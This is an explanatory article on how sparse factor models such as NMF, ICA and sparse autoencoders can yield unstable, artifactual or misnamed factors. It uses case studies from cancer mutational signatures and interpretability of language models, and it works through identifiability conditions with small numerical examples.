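# What genomics and neuroimaging learned when sparse factor models produced misleading biology

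## What is a sparse factor model, and in what ways can its factors mislead?

A factor model approximates a table of data as a sum of a few patterns, each multiplied by how active it is in each sample. Cancer researchers use factor models to look for the processes that caused a tumor's mutations, geneticists use them to describe ancestry, and neuroscientists use them to divide brain scans into networks. In the 2020s AI researchers took up a version of the same model, the sparse autoencoder, to search for interpretable features inside language models. Researchers in these fields use factor models largely because they reduce a table too large to read to a short list of factors that a person can try to name. Some of the factors biologists named turned out to be unstable, some came from the method or the measurement, and some had the wrong name.

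### The data table and its factors

The usual notation puts the data in a table X, with one row for each measurement and one column for each sample. In a study of gene activity the rows are genes and the columns are pieces of tissue. The model is

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a pattern, the fixed profile of one factor across all the measurements. The matching row of H lists the factor's activities, meaning how strongly the pattern is present in each sample. The analyst chooses the number of factors, called the rank. Names vary between fields, sometimes confusingly. *Enter the Matrix* (Stein-O'Brien, Arora and colleagues, 2018), a review for biologists, calls H the "pattern matrix" and W the "amplitude matrix".

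A café makes a convenient example. Suppose that it records the ingredients it uses each day but not the dishes it cooks.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Eggs | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Milk | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Cheese | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two recipes account for the whole table. A batch of pancakes takes 2 units of flour, 1 of eggs and 2 of milk, and a batch of omelettes takes 3 of eggs and 1 of cheese. The café made three batches of pancakes and one of omelettes on Monday, two of omelettes and no pancakes on Tuesday, and two of pancakes and no omelettes on Wednesday. The recipes are the patterns, and the numbers of batches are the activities. An analyst who sees only the ledger has to work out both at once.

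Over a 30-day month the ledger would hold 120 numbers, while two recipes and their daily batches need only 68 (8 for W and 60 for H). Doubling a recipe and halving its batches leaves the product WH unchanged, as does listing the recipes in another order, so analysts ignore differences of scale and order. More substantial changes to W and H can also leave the fit unchanged. Sompairac, Nazarov and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, call the problem "heavily underdetermined" for this reason, and every method adds a requirement to get an answer. One such requirement is a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that favors some solutions over others that fit equally well.

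### Why researchers wanted sparsity and nonnegativity

Nonnegativity forbids negative entries, so factors can add to one another but cannot cancel. This suits quantities such as mutation counts, which cannot fall below zero. Hoyer notes in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that it also matches the intuition that a whole is the sum of its parts.

Sparsity means having few nonzero entries, and the analyst must choose where to impose it. Hoyer imagines a doctor with a table of symptoms by patients. Most diseases are rare but each can cause many symptoms, so the doctor should require sparse activities but not sparse patterns. For a collection of pictures, it may make sense to require both, since an object appears in few pictures and covers a small part of each. Sparse activities explain each sample with few factors, while sparse patterns make the factors easier to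 name.

Sparsity can also reduce statistical error. If only k of p known patterns are active in a sample, the error in reconstructing that sample from noisy measurements can scale with k log p instead of p, according to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014). With 256 patterns and five active, this is roughly 28 instead of 256, ignoring constants. A sparse model can therefore use more patterns than there are measurements. However, the practical algorithms that achieve this rate need patterns that overlap little, and Mairal and colleagues note that patterns learned from data usually overlap too much.

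### Four methods and two relatives

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of W and H to be zero or positive. Its most common form minimizes the squared difference between X and WH. W and H are often sparse, but only as a side effect. Hoyer's version lets the user set the sparsity of each.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows negative entries and looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain it with two people talking at once in a room where two microphones each record a different weighted sum of the voices. ICA can recover the voices from the recordings alone if they are independent and do not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. One common way to find the components is to minimize a smoothed version of their absolute values while holding their variance fixed,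 as Hyvärinen (2013) describes in a later review, *Independent component analysis*. This is close to a sparsity penalty on the components, although it seldom produces exact zeros. With gene data, the analyst can make either the patterns or the activities independent. Sompairac and colleagues report that both choices are common and that it can take some effort to find out which one a study made.

Sparse dictionary learning comes from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and searched for patterns that could rebuild each patch with few of them active. In the notation above, the method minimizes

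‖X − WH‖² + λ × (a penalty on the activities H)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and it also limits the size of the patterns. Without that limit the patterns could grow and the activities shrink until the penalty had no effect. Only the activities have to be sparse, both matrices may contain negative numbers, and the patterns may outnumber the measurements. Olshausen and Field obtained small, oriented, edge-like patterns that resemble the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. They also ran the program on artificial images that they had composed from known sparse components, and it recovered the components.

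The sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same template to the internal activations of a neural network, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out. Each column of X now lists the numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one word or word fragment. The SAE's decoder holds the patterns, which AI researchers call feature directions. Its encoder is a small network that computes the activities in a single step, whereas classical dictionary learning solves an optimization problem for every sample. SAEs usually have many more features than the activations have dimensions, because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this hypothesis, called superposition. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction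 and sparse activities. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that achieving both does not establish that the result matches the structure researchers hoped to recover.

Some of the most instructive cases in population genetics and neuroscience involve two related methods that are neither sparse nor nonnegative. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds patterns at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the data's variation each captures. Canonical correlation analysis takes two tables about the same samples, such as brain connections and psychiatric symptoms, and finds a weighted sum of the variables in each table so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Both methods reduce large tables to a few factors that researchers are tempted to name, and both can lead to the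 same errors as sparse factor models.

### How to tell whether two factors are the same

Two analyses rarely return identical numbers, so researchers need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the cosine between two patterns a and b:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions, whatever their scale, and 0 when they have no nonzero entries in the same positions. It can be negative only if some entries are negative.

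Suppose the analyst repeats the café analysis on a random half of the month's days and gets two new patterns, A and B. The cosine between pancakes and B is (8 + 3 + 8) / (3 × 6.40), or 0.99. The table gives all four comparisons, listing ingredients in the order flour, eggs, milk, cheese.

| | A (2, 3, 2, 1) | B (4, 3, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancakes (2, 1, 2, 0) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Omelettes (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

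Factors come out in arbitrary order, so the analyst has to match the new ones to the old ones. If the analyst matched each new pattern to its nearest old one, both A and B would count as pancakes. One-to-one matching prevents this by choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, which are pancakes with B and omelettes with A. A cutoff decides which pairs count as the same factor. At 0.9, a threshold that Lamsiyah and colleagues report from a test of SAEs on synthetic data, only the pancake recipe is recovered, while at 0.7 both recipes are. Sompairac and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which accepts a pair only if each factor is the other's best match. Under that rule the omelettes fail at any cutoff, because A is closer to pancakes.

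The cutoff also has to suit the kind of data. Two long patterns filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 because all their entries are positive, while random patterns with entries of either sign have a cosine near 0. A similarity of 0.75 could therefore be unremarkable for NMF but striking for an SAE. Hyvärinen describes a test for ICA that addresses this by comparing the similarity between components from separate datasets with the similarity that random rotations of the data would give.

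### Four ways a factor can mislead

The simplest problem is an unstable factor, which changes when somebody reanalyzes the same data. NMF and ICA programs start from random numbers and improve the fit step by step, so they can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues warn biologists to check for this before interpreting the factors. Factors can also change with the rank, which is the number of components requested. Sompairac and colleagues explain that adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged in PCA but alters all of them in NMF and ICA. Not every such change is a failure. They describe a factor for the overall presence of immune cells in tumors that splits, at higher ranks, into separate factors for T cells, B cells and macrophages.

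Analysts test stability by rerunning the analysis with other random starts, other settings or subsets of the samples, and keeping the factors that return. This check is useful, and Hyvärinen wrote in 2013 that many studies of ICA components skipped validation altogether. But stability rules out only this first kind of error, and a factor that returns every time can still mislead in three other ways.

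A factor may be a product of the method. Hoyer ran non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) twice on the same set of face photographs, measuring sparsity on a scale from 0 (all entries equal) to 1 (a single nonzero entry). When he set the sparsity of the patterns to 0.8, the program returned local parts of faces. When he instead set the sparsity of the activities to 0.8 and left the patterns free, it returned whole faces. Because the photographs were the same in both runs, the parts cannot count as a discovery about faces without an independent reason for choosing the first setting.

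Olshausen and Field give a starker example from PCA. The leading components of natural image patches look like oriented stripes, but components that look identical appear when the images are noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail and no edges. The stripes are therefore not evidence of edges in the scenes. Such noise is an example of null data, which is built to lack the structure the analyst is looking for. Null data can expose a misleading factor that rerunning the analysis would not, however many times it was repeated.

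Sometimes the method determines only how a real difference is divided among factors. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues applied PCA, ICA and NMF to gene activity in 12 brain tissues from seven donors. ICA put two of the donors into one factor, with opposite signs, while NMF gave each of them a separate factor. The two donors did differ, but NMF needed two factors to show it because it doesn't allow negative numbers.

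A stable factor can also reflect something real but of no biological interest. Contaminated samples and head movement in a scanner, for example, both leave consistent traces in data. Sompairac and colleagues cite a study of 198 bladder cancers in which one of the most stable components followed the dates when the laboratory prepared the samples. The researchers discovered this effect only by comparing the component's activities with the dates. Even replicating a factor in independently collected data does not rule out a nuisance effect if the new data share it. One factor appeared in several bladder cancer datasets and was strongly associated with the type of surgery used to remove the tissue. It was partly biological, since it also included genes that cells switch on quickly in response to stress and other signals. Researchers call a factor an artifact when the method, measurement or sampling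 produced it, rather than the process it is supposed to represent.

Finally, researchers can give a real factor the wrong name. Biologists usually name a gene factor by comparing its most heavily weighted genes with published lists, and Sompairac and colleagues say that assigning a meaning "remains a major problem" for ICA in biology. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the description of an SAE feature as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers should predict which new examples will activate the feature, including examples that lack the described property but closely resemble ones that have it. The examples that activate a feature most strongly are, on their own, weak evidence for a label.

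Even a correctly named pattern can be assigned to the wrong samples. Deciding which known patterns are active in a given sample is called attribution, and it is a separate task from discovering the patterns. Suppose the café also makes quiche, with 2 units of flour, 4 of eggs, 2 of milk and 1 of cheese. One quiche uses exactly the same ingredients as one batch of pancakes and one of omelettes together. All three recipes are correct, but if a day's totals match these amounts, we cannot tell from the ledger which dishes the kitchen made. A method that favors sparse activities will select quiche, which needs one active factor instead of two, even if the kitchen made pancakes and omelettes. Mairal and colleagues advise caution because the activities that describe a sample may not be unique when patterns overlap.

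## Why can the same data support several factorizations?

The quiche made the café's ledger ambiguous even for someone who knew every recipe. An analyst who also has to infer the recipes faces a larger ambiguity, which comes from ordinary matrix algebra. Take a factorization WH of rank R and any invertible table Q with R rows and R columns. Then

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The columns of WQ are new patterns, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and Q⁻¹H holds the activities that compensate for the change. Both factorizations give the same number in every cell of the data table, so no measure of fit can separate them, however precise the measurements. Q has R² entries, of which R only rescale the patterns. At rank 10, that leaves 90 numbers that the analyst could vary freely.

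Constraints rule out some choices of Q. Requiring W and H to be nonnegative, for example, rules out any Q that produces a negative entry in either matrix. A factorization is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the factors. Identifiability depends on the data set as well as the method.

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compares two methods that each extracted five topics from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of identifiability, mixed the stories together, with one topic combining words about a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas. A method designed to be identifiable under mild conditions gave five word lists that match five separate stories. Readers can spot the mixed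 topic because they know the stories, but a biologist looking for unknown processes has no known answers to compare the results with.

### Two explanations of three tumors

Suppose three tumors carry two types of mutation. Tumor A has 3,000 mutations of type one and 1,000 of type two, written in thousands as (3, 1). Tumor B has (1, 3) and tumor C has (2, 2). More than one nonnegative factorization fits these counts exactly. One uses the single-type patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each process causes one type of mutation. Another uses the blended patterns (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), so each process causes three times as many mutations of one type as of the other.

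| | Single-type patterns | Blended patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) |
| Activities in tumor A | 3 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
| Activities in tumor B | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| Activities in tumor C | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Zeros in the patterns | 2 | 0 |
| Zeros in the activities | 0 | 2 |
| Area spanned by the patterns | 1 | 1/2 |

The table Q that turns one solution into the other has the blended patterns as its columns. Multiplying the original activities by its inverse, which has rows (3/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 3/2), gives the blended activities. For tumor A, these are 3/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 4 and −1/2 × 3 + 3/2 × 1 = 0.

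The single-type patterns imply that both processes were active in all three tumors, whereas the blended patterns imply that tumors A and B each had only one. Requiring sparse patterns produces the single-type solution, while requiring either sparse activities or patterns that span the smallest area produces the blended one. The data from the three tumors provide no basis for choosing among these requirements.

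Even when we ask for sparse activities, the preferred solution can depend on how the patterns are scaled. Software often replaces the count of nonzero activities with an L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values. If the entries of each pattern must sum to 1, as in the table, the activities add up to 12 in both solutions, so the penalty is the same. If each pattern must instead have length 1, the total is still 12 for the single-type patterns but about 9.49 for the blended ones, so the penalty favors the blended account of the biology.

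More data could rule out the blended patterns but not the single-type patterns. Fitting the blended patterns to a fourth tumor with counts (5, 1) would require activities of 7 and −1, and activities cannot be negative. The single-type patterns fit any pair of nonnegative counts.

### The cone picture

Each sample can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per measurement. Because the activities are nonnegative, every sample lies inside the cone whose edges are the patterns. Because the patterns are also nonnegative, this cone lies within the region where no coordinate is negative. Any cone with R edges that encloses the data and stays within this region gives an exact NMF solution of rank R. In the tumor example, the region is a quarter of the plane and the cone is a wedge. The blended patterns form the narrowest wedge that contains all three tumors, and the single-type patterns form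 the widest wedge the region allows. Every wedge in between is also a solution, so there are infinitely many.

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), used this picture to ask when NMF has only one solution. If there are as many patterns as measurements and the data contain no zeros, the solution is never unique, because the whole nonnegative region and a slightly narrower cone both enclose the samples. Only samples on the region's boundaries can prevent the cone from narrowing.

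Laursen (2024) explains in *Non-negative matrix factorization for cancer genomics* that a formula gives the whole range of solutions for rank 2. One pattern can absorb some of the other, up to the smallest share that the other has in any sample. In the single-type solution, the type-two pattern has its smallest share, 1/4, in tumor A, so the type-one pattern can shift from (1, 0) only as far as (3/4, 1/4). A tumor with no type-two mutations would have prevented any such shift. Zeros in the patterns limit shifts in the opposite direction, because subtracting one pattern from another must not produce negative entries.

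No such formula exists for high ranks, so Laursen and Hobolth wrote a program that repeatedly picks two patterns, mixes them by a random permissible amount and records the result. For mutation counts, the range of solutions was usually small but sometimes large enough to matter. It was wider when patterns resembled one another or were flat, with mutations spread evenly over many types.

### When NMF has only one solution

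The oldest guarantees of a unique factorization rely on a condition called separability. Activities are separable if every factor has at least one sample in which it alone is active. Patterns are separable if each has at least one measurement to which no other pattern contributes. Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF has a unique solution for a family of images made of movable parts. Each part must have a pixel of its own in each position, and the collection must include every combination of positions.

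Donoho and Stodden tested their conditions for a unique non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. A standard NMF program correctly separated the 16 limb positions, but "ghosts" of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violated the conditions because it was present in every image. Since each limb is always in exactly one of its four positions, adding the torso to all four patterns for one limb reproduces every image just as well as keeping the torso separate. A biological process that is equally active in every sample could contaminate other factors in the same way.

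Real data seldom satisfy separability for both patterns and activities. Laursen notes that this would require tumors with a single active signature, whereas most tumors combine several. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls the requirement "rather strong" and gives conditions under which some factors are unique even if others are not. An analyst may therefore have good reason to trust one factor but not another from the same factorization.

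Fu and colleagues review a weaker condition, that the factors be "sufficiently scattered". With three factors, one can scale each sample's activities to sum to 1 and plot the sample in a triangle whose corners represent the patterns. Separability requires a sample at every corner, whereas, apart from a technical exception, the weaker condition requires only that the samples surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Each side must have samples on it, but no sample needs to be at a corner. If the activities and the patterns are both sufficiently scattered, the exact NMF solution is unique. In simulations with random activities, the activities almost always met the condition when each of the R factors was absent from at least R − 1 samples.

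The condition is often harder to meet for the patterns than for the activities. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that activities typically contain enough zeros, while patterns in many applications do not. For instance, the light that a material reflects may not fall to zero at any wavelength. An analyst also cannot simply check the condition before trusting a result, because it applies to the true patterns and activities, which are unknown. Even for a given table, the check is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always works.

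### Minimum-volume NMF

Researchers in remote sensing needed a method for patterns without zeros. In 1994 Craig proposed choosing the smallest enclosing shape whose corners could be the patterns. In its modern form, minimum-volume NMF solves

minimize det(WᵀW), subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0 and activities that sum to 1 in each sample

where the determinant measures the squared volume that the patterns span and the rule about sums fixes the scale. Fu and colleagues report a proof that the solution is unique and correct if the true activities are sufficiently scattered and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The patterns themselves may be completely free of zeros, so the method needs a condition on only one of the two tables.

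This makes the condition on the activities more important. If the blended patterns caused the mutations in the three tumors, minimum volume finds them, because tumors A and B each contain only one process. But if the single-type patterns were the true ones and every tumor were a mixture, the method would still return the blended patterns on every run. Minimum volume is a regularizer like sparsity, and its answer is correct only if some samples come close enough to containing few processes.

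In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) point out that even very little noise in the data can move the minimum-volume solution far from the truth when the activities only just meet the usual condition. They prove that the method approximately recovers the patterns if the samples extend further toward the corners and the noise is small enough. Their error bound grows with the square root of the noise. When there are almost pure samples of every factor, the part of the bound that depends on noise grows only in proportion to it.

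The assumptions may suit some kinds of data well. In *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal* (2024), Jin, Gulhan and colleagues argue that tumor mutations satisfy these assumptions, and they built their program around the method.

### Conditions for ICA and dictionary learning

ICA requires independent sources rather than zeros. It also needs at least as many measurements as sources, the measurements must mix the sources in sufficiently different proportions, and at most one source can be Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud when plotted against each other. Rotating the axes leaves the cloud unchanged, so every rotation gives another pair of independent sources. A single Gaussian source doesn't cause this problem because there is no second one to mix it with.

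But ICA's assumption of independence can be badly wrong. Donoho and Stodden explain that it cannot hold for their stick figures, because a limb cannot be in two positions at once. Biological processes that share a cause or suppress each other are not independent either.

A first question in sparse dictionary learning is whether a sample has a unique sparse description when the patterns are already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical answer in terms of the "spark", the smallest number of patterns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no sample has two different descriptions that each use at most m patterns. At the café, the quiche recipe equals the pancake recipe plus the omelette recipe, so the spark of the three recipes is 3. The guarantee therefore covers days when the kitchen made one kind of dish, but not days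 when it made two.

Finding unknown patterns takes many samples with varied combinations. Suppose every sample has two active patterns. Samples with the same pair then lie on one plane, and a pattern that occurs with several partners lies along the line where the planes for those pairs cross. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) summarizes formal results showing that if the activities are exactly sparse and well spread over different combinations, the data determine the patterns up to order and scale, and the result is stable under noise.

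Levine adds that neural network activations violate these assumptions because their features tend to occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under conditions that include limited co-occurrence, few features per sample and clearly different directions. But according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is "poorly understood" whether SAEs learn patterns distinct enough to give each sample a unique sparse code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes avoiding this problem by fine-tuning the language model so that its activations become sparse combinations of patterns with little overlap. This makes the altered model's features identifiable but doesn't determine what the original model's features were.

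### Why factors that occur together merge or split

Co-occurrence is a particular problem for methods with an L1 penalty. Let u and v be two patterns of length 1 at right angles, and suppose that v never occurs without u, just as a labrador is always a dog. The samples are then either u (some other dog) or u + v (a labrador). A dictionary with the two true patterns describes a labrador with an activity of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2. Now replace v with the composite pattern

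c = (u + v)/√2

which also has length 1. A labrador is √2 times c, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Other dogs still cost 1. The new dictionary has the same number of patterns and reconstructs every sample exactly, so the merged solution wins. Counting active patterns instead of adding up activities would not help, because the labrador would then cost 1 instead of 2.

The cone picture gives the same result. The data lie between u and u + v, so a cone with edges u and c can be narrower than one with edges u and v. If v sometimes occurred alone, no nonnegative combination of u and c could reproduce it, and an exact solution would need a wider cone. But most programs allow some error if it lowers the penalty. If v alone is rare enough, the lower penalty on labradors outweighs the error on those few samples.

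Merging also changes the meaning of u, which now represents "dogs except labradors". SAE researchers call this gap feature absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. The dictionary can avoid this by leaving a gap in the broader feature, or by splitting it into narrow, mutually exclusive ones, such as one for each breed.

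A larger dictionary makes further splitting more likely. Whenever a sample combines two patterns, a third pattern in the sample's own direction would represent it with less total activity. With enough patterns, the best solution can have a separate one for each direction in the data. Analysts therefore can't expect the number of features to settle at the true value as the rank grows. Correlation alone need not cause merging or splitting. According to Dorrell, two features can remain separate if each still varies over its full range when the other is off.

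These results describe the optimal dictionary, which training may not find. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violating pairs among about 3,700 features on the kind of text used for training. This is encouraging for the theory, although the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 3,500 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only when another did. None of the SAEs merged two features by the study's definition, and none of the 2,400 with enough patterns to recover all 256 features did so. The 200 runs that followed the original protocol reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the median cosine between a true feature and its closest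 learned pattern averaged 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, and the activities were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the length of training in one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia could not determine whether the gap between theory and training came from the simple encoder, the larger number of features, the limited sample or the path that training took.

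## Why did two programs find different mutational signatures in the same tumors?

In 2020 an international team of cancer researchers ran two NMF programs on the genomes of 2,780 tumors. The resulting lists of factors were similar in many ways but differed in length and in the shapes of several factors.

The data were counts of mutations. Different causes of mutation tend to change different letters of DNA. Ultraviolet light, for example, mostly turns C into T. There are 12 possible single-letter changes, but researchers record only the six that start from C or T, because C always pairs with G and T with A, so a change on one strand implies a matching change on the other. They also record the letters just before and after the changed one. With four options on each side, this gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 classes.

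The data table has a row for each of 96 mutation classes and a column for each tumor. A mutational signature gives the share of a process's mutations that falls in each class, and its activity is the number of mutations the process contributed to a tumor. Signature SBS1 (SBS stands for single-base substitution) consists almost entirely of C-to-T changes where the next letter is G. SBS5, whose cause is unknown, is "flat", meaning that its mutations spread over nearly all the classes. *Accuracy of mutational signature software on correlated signatures* (Wu, Chua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tumor with about 300 mutations from SBS1 and 2,000 from SBS5. The tumor's 96 counts are roughly 300 times SBS1 plus 2,000 times SBS5.

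### Two lists from 2,780 genomes

Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues (2020) built their catalog of signatures with two independently developed programs to see how much the results depend on the method (*Supplementary Note 2*). In the 2,624 tumors with ordinary numbers of mutations, SigProfiler found 31 single-base signatures and SignatureAnalyzer found 35. In the other 156 tumors, which were hypermutated and contained 53% of all the mutations, SigProfiler found 13 further signatures and SignatureAnalyzer found 25. Many signatures from the two programs were similar enough for the team to give them the same name. The signatures that differed in shape were mainly flat ones. SignatureAnalyzer also used more signatures to explain the tumors.

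The two programs started from slightly different tables. SigProfiler's reference analysis used the 96 classes. SignatureAnalyzer recorded two bases on each side of the change, which gives 1,536 classes, and added 161 classes of double substitutions and small insertions and deletions. It also processed the hypermutated tumors in a separate step. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the input rather than the factorization.

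### How each program chose the number of signatures

SigProfiler factorizes the table repeatedly at each candidate rank, usually 1,024 times, with different random starts and resampled counts. It then clusters the resulting signatures. A rank is stable if the signatures within each cluster closely resemble one another. The analyst looks for a rank with high stability and low reconstruction error, and checks the solutions at other ranks for signatures that have failed to split or have split too far. The program then sets aside the tumors it has reconstructed well and repeats the procedure on the rest, which makes rare signatures more likely to appear.

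SignatureAnalyzer uses automatic relevance determination, which starts with more signatures than it should need and removes those that improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. The method favors sparsity in both the signatures and their activities. The team ran it ten times and kept the solution with the highest posterior probability.

Both approaches have been criticized. In *De novo mutational signature discovery in tumor genomes using SparseSignatures*, Lal, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the trade-off between error and stability ambiguous and object that repeating the search on poorly fitted tumors adds signatures with little to prevent overfitting. In *bayesNMF*, Landy, Basava and Parmigiani (2025) describe manual selection as slow and potentially subjective, and they criticize the automatic alternatives for not reporting how uncertain the chosen number of signatures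 is.

Both programs also limit how many signatures they assign to each tumor. The limit reflects a belief, stated by Alexandrov and colleagues, that "a limited set of mutational processes contribute to individual cancer genomes". They argue that a good fit is not enough, because 96 signatures with one mutation class each would reproduce every tumor exactly but reveal nothing about the causes. The single-type patterns in the three-tumor example had the same defect. This argument doesn't show that a preference for few processes is correct. The team most often assigned three signatures to a tumor, but that can't confirm the preference because the programs were designed to keep the number small.

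### Bleeding and splitting

Tumors with extreme numbers of mutations can distort the signatures found in all the others. Suppose a melanoma has 200,000 mutations from ultraviolet light and 2,000 from aging. A 1% error in the ultraviolet signature misplaces 2,000 mutations, as many as aging caused. A program that minimizes the total error may then distort the aging signature to compensate for the error in the ultraviolet one. Alexandrov and colleagues say that signatures of strong processes can capture mutations from other processes and "bleed" into other signatures.

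SignatureAnalyzer's separate step for hypermutated tumors was meant to reduce bleeding. With SigProfiler, the team extracted signatures from all the tumors together and also from each cancer type alone. Analyzing one cancer type at a time leaves fewer signatures that could interfere with one another, while analyzing all the tumors together provides more tumors for separating processes that tend to occur together.

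Several signatures from the earlier catalog split in the new analysis. The best-known case is SBS7, the signature of ultraviolet light, which became four signatures. SBS7a and SBS7b contain mainly C-to-T changes with different neighboring bases, SBS7c contains mainly T-to-A changes, and SBS7d contains mainly T-to-C changes. The team suggested that ultraviolet light starts several distinct processes whose activities are closely but not perfectly correlated. They acknowledged that "splitting of signatures can also be a mathematical artefact".

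Alexandrov and colleagues gave several reasons for accepting the four parts. SigProfiler completely separated all four when it analyzed the consortium's genomes from every cancer type together, and again in a joint analysis of other whole genomes. When it analyzed only melanomas, SBS7c and SBS7d remained partly mixed in both collections. The team also counted 157,012 T-to-A changes and 128,411 T-to-C changes in the contexts typical of SBS7c and SBS7d, and concluded that both signatures were needed to explain them.

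The counts are the weaker evidence, because a single ultraviolet signature with peaks in those classes could also produce them if the proportions were the same in every tumor. The team reports that the proportions varied between tumors, which is stronger evidence because one fixed pattern cannot reproduce that variation. The second collection adds some replication, but the same program analyzed both collections and could have made the same error twice.

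With too few mutations, signatures merge instead. The team repeated the analysis using only the exome, the small protein-coding part of the genome. SigProfiler found 17 signatures, about a third as many as in the whole genomes. Most of them closely resembled signatures from the full data, but one combined SBS2 and SBS13, which come from the same family of enzymes and usually occur together. SignatureAnalyzer found 12, none of which strongly resembled any it had found in the whole genomes. The team attributed this to SignatureAnalyzer's larger table, which spread the few remaining mutations over too many classes.

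### Why flat signatures are hard to recover

Flat signatures have few of the zeros that limit how far one pattern can shift toward or away from another. Let a be a flat signature and b any other signature. The fit stays the same if we replace a with

a′ = (a − t × b) / (1 − t)

and transfer a fraction t of a's activity to b in every tumor. Suppose a has an equal share, 1/96, in every class and b has a quarter of its mutations in each of four classes. Then t can rise to 1/24, at which point a′ has nothing left in those four classes. Even so, the cosine between a and a′ is about 0.98, so an analyst would count them as the same signature. The exchange can be much larger if b is also flat. If b is never more than twice as large as a in any class, t can reach 1/2.

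Jin and colleagues, who built the minimum-volume program MuSiCal, produced this kind of distortion in a simulation. They mixed four known signatures, SBS3, SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23, and tried to recover them with standard NMF. Three were accurate, but the flat SBS3 had too little weight in the classes where the others were strong. When Jin and colleagues matched the distorted pattern to the catalog, the best description included SBS39, which they had not put into the data, so a researcher who didn't know the true signatures could have reported a process that was absent.

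Minimum-volume NMF recovered SBS3 without this distortion. In simulations of individual tumor types, it reduced the average cosine error (one minus the cosine similarity) by 67–98% compared with standard NMF. Standard NMF did better on some sparse signatures, but both methods had negligible errors on those.

These simulations suited the method, however. Jin and colleagues drew the activities from a distribution in which a few signatures usually dominate each tumor, and minimum-volume NMF works best with samples whose mutations come almost entirely from one signature. They chose the distribution to resemble the activities that the 2020 team had reported, but that team's programs favored solutions with few signatures per tumor. The large gain therefore depends partly on the same assumption that activities are sparse.

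The shape of SBS40, a flat signature, remains unsettled even in real tumors. Its cosine similarity is 0.88 with SBS3 and 0.83 with SBS5. When Jin and colleagues reanalyzed the consortium's genomes, the share of SBS40 mutations that start from T rose from 41% to 57%, and they replaced the catalog's version of the signature with their own. *Ancestry and somatic profile indicate acral melanoma origin and prognosis* (2026) reports that the standard catalog now includes SBS40a, a signature first identified in kidney cancer.

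### What tests with known answers found

Alexandrov and colleagues tested both programs on artificial tumors made from known signatures. To make the tumors realistic, they based each program's main test on that program's own results from real tumors. SignatureAnalyzer's test data contained 39 signatures and SigProfiler's contained 21. The table shows how many signatures each program found, with their average cosine similarity to the true ones in brackets.

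| Artificial data | SignatureAnalyzer (39 true) | SigProfiler (21 true) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 whole genomes | 40 (0.968) | 19 (0.965) |
| 1,350 whole genomes | 38 (0.979) | 16 (0.939) |
| 2,700 exomes | 18 (0.863) | 8 (0.825) |

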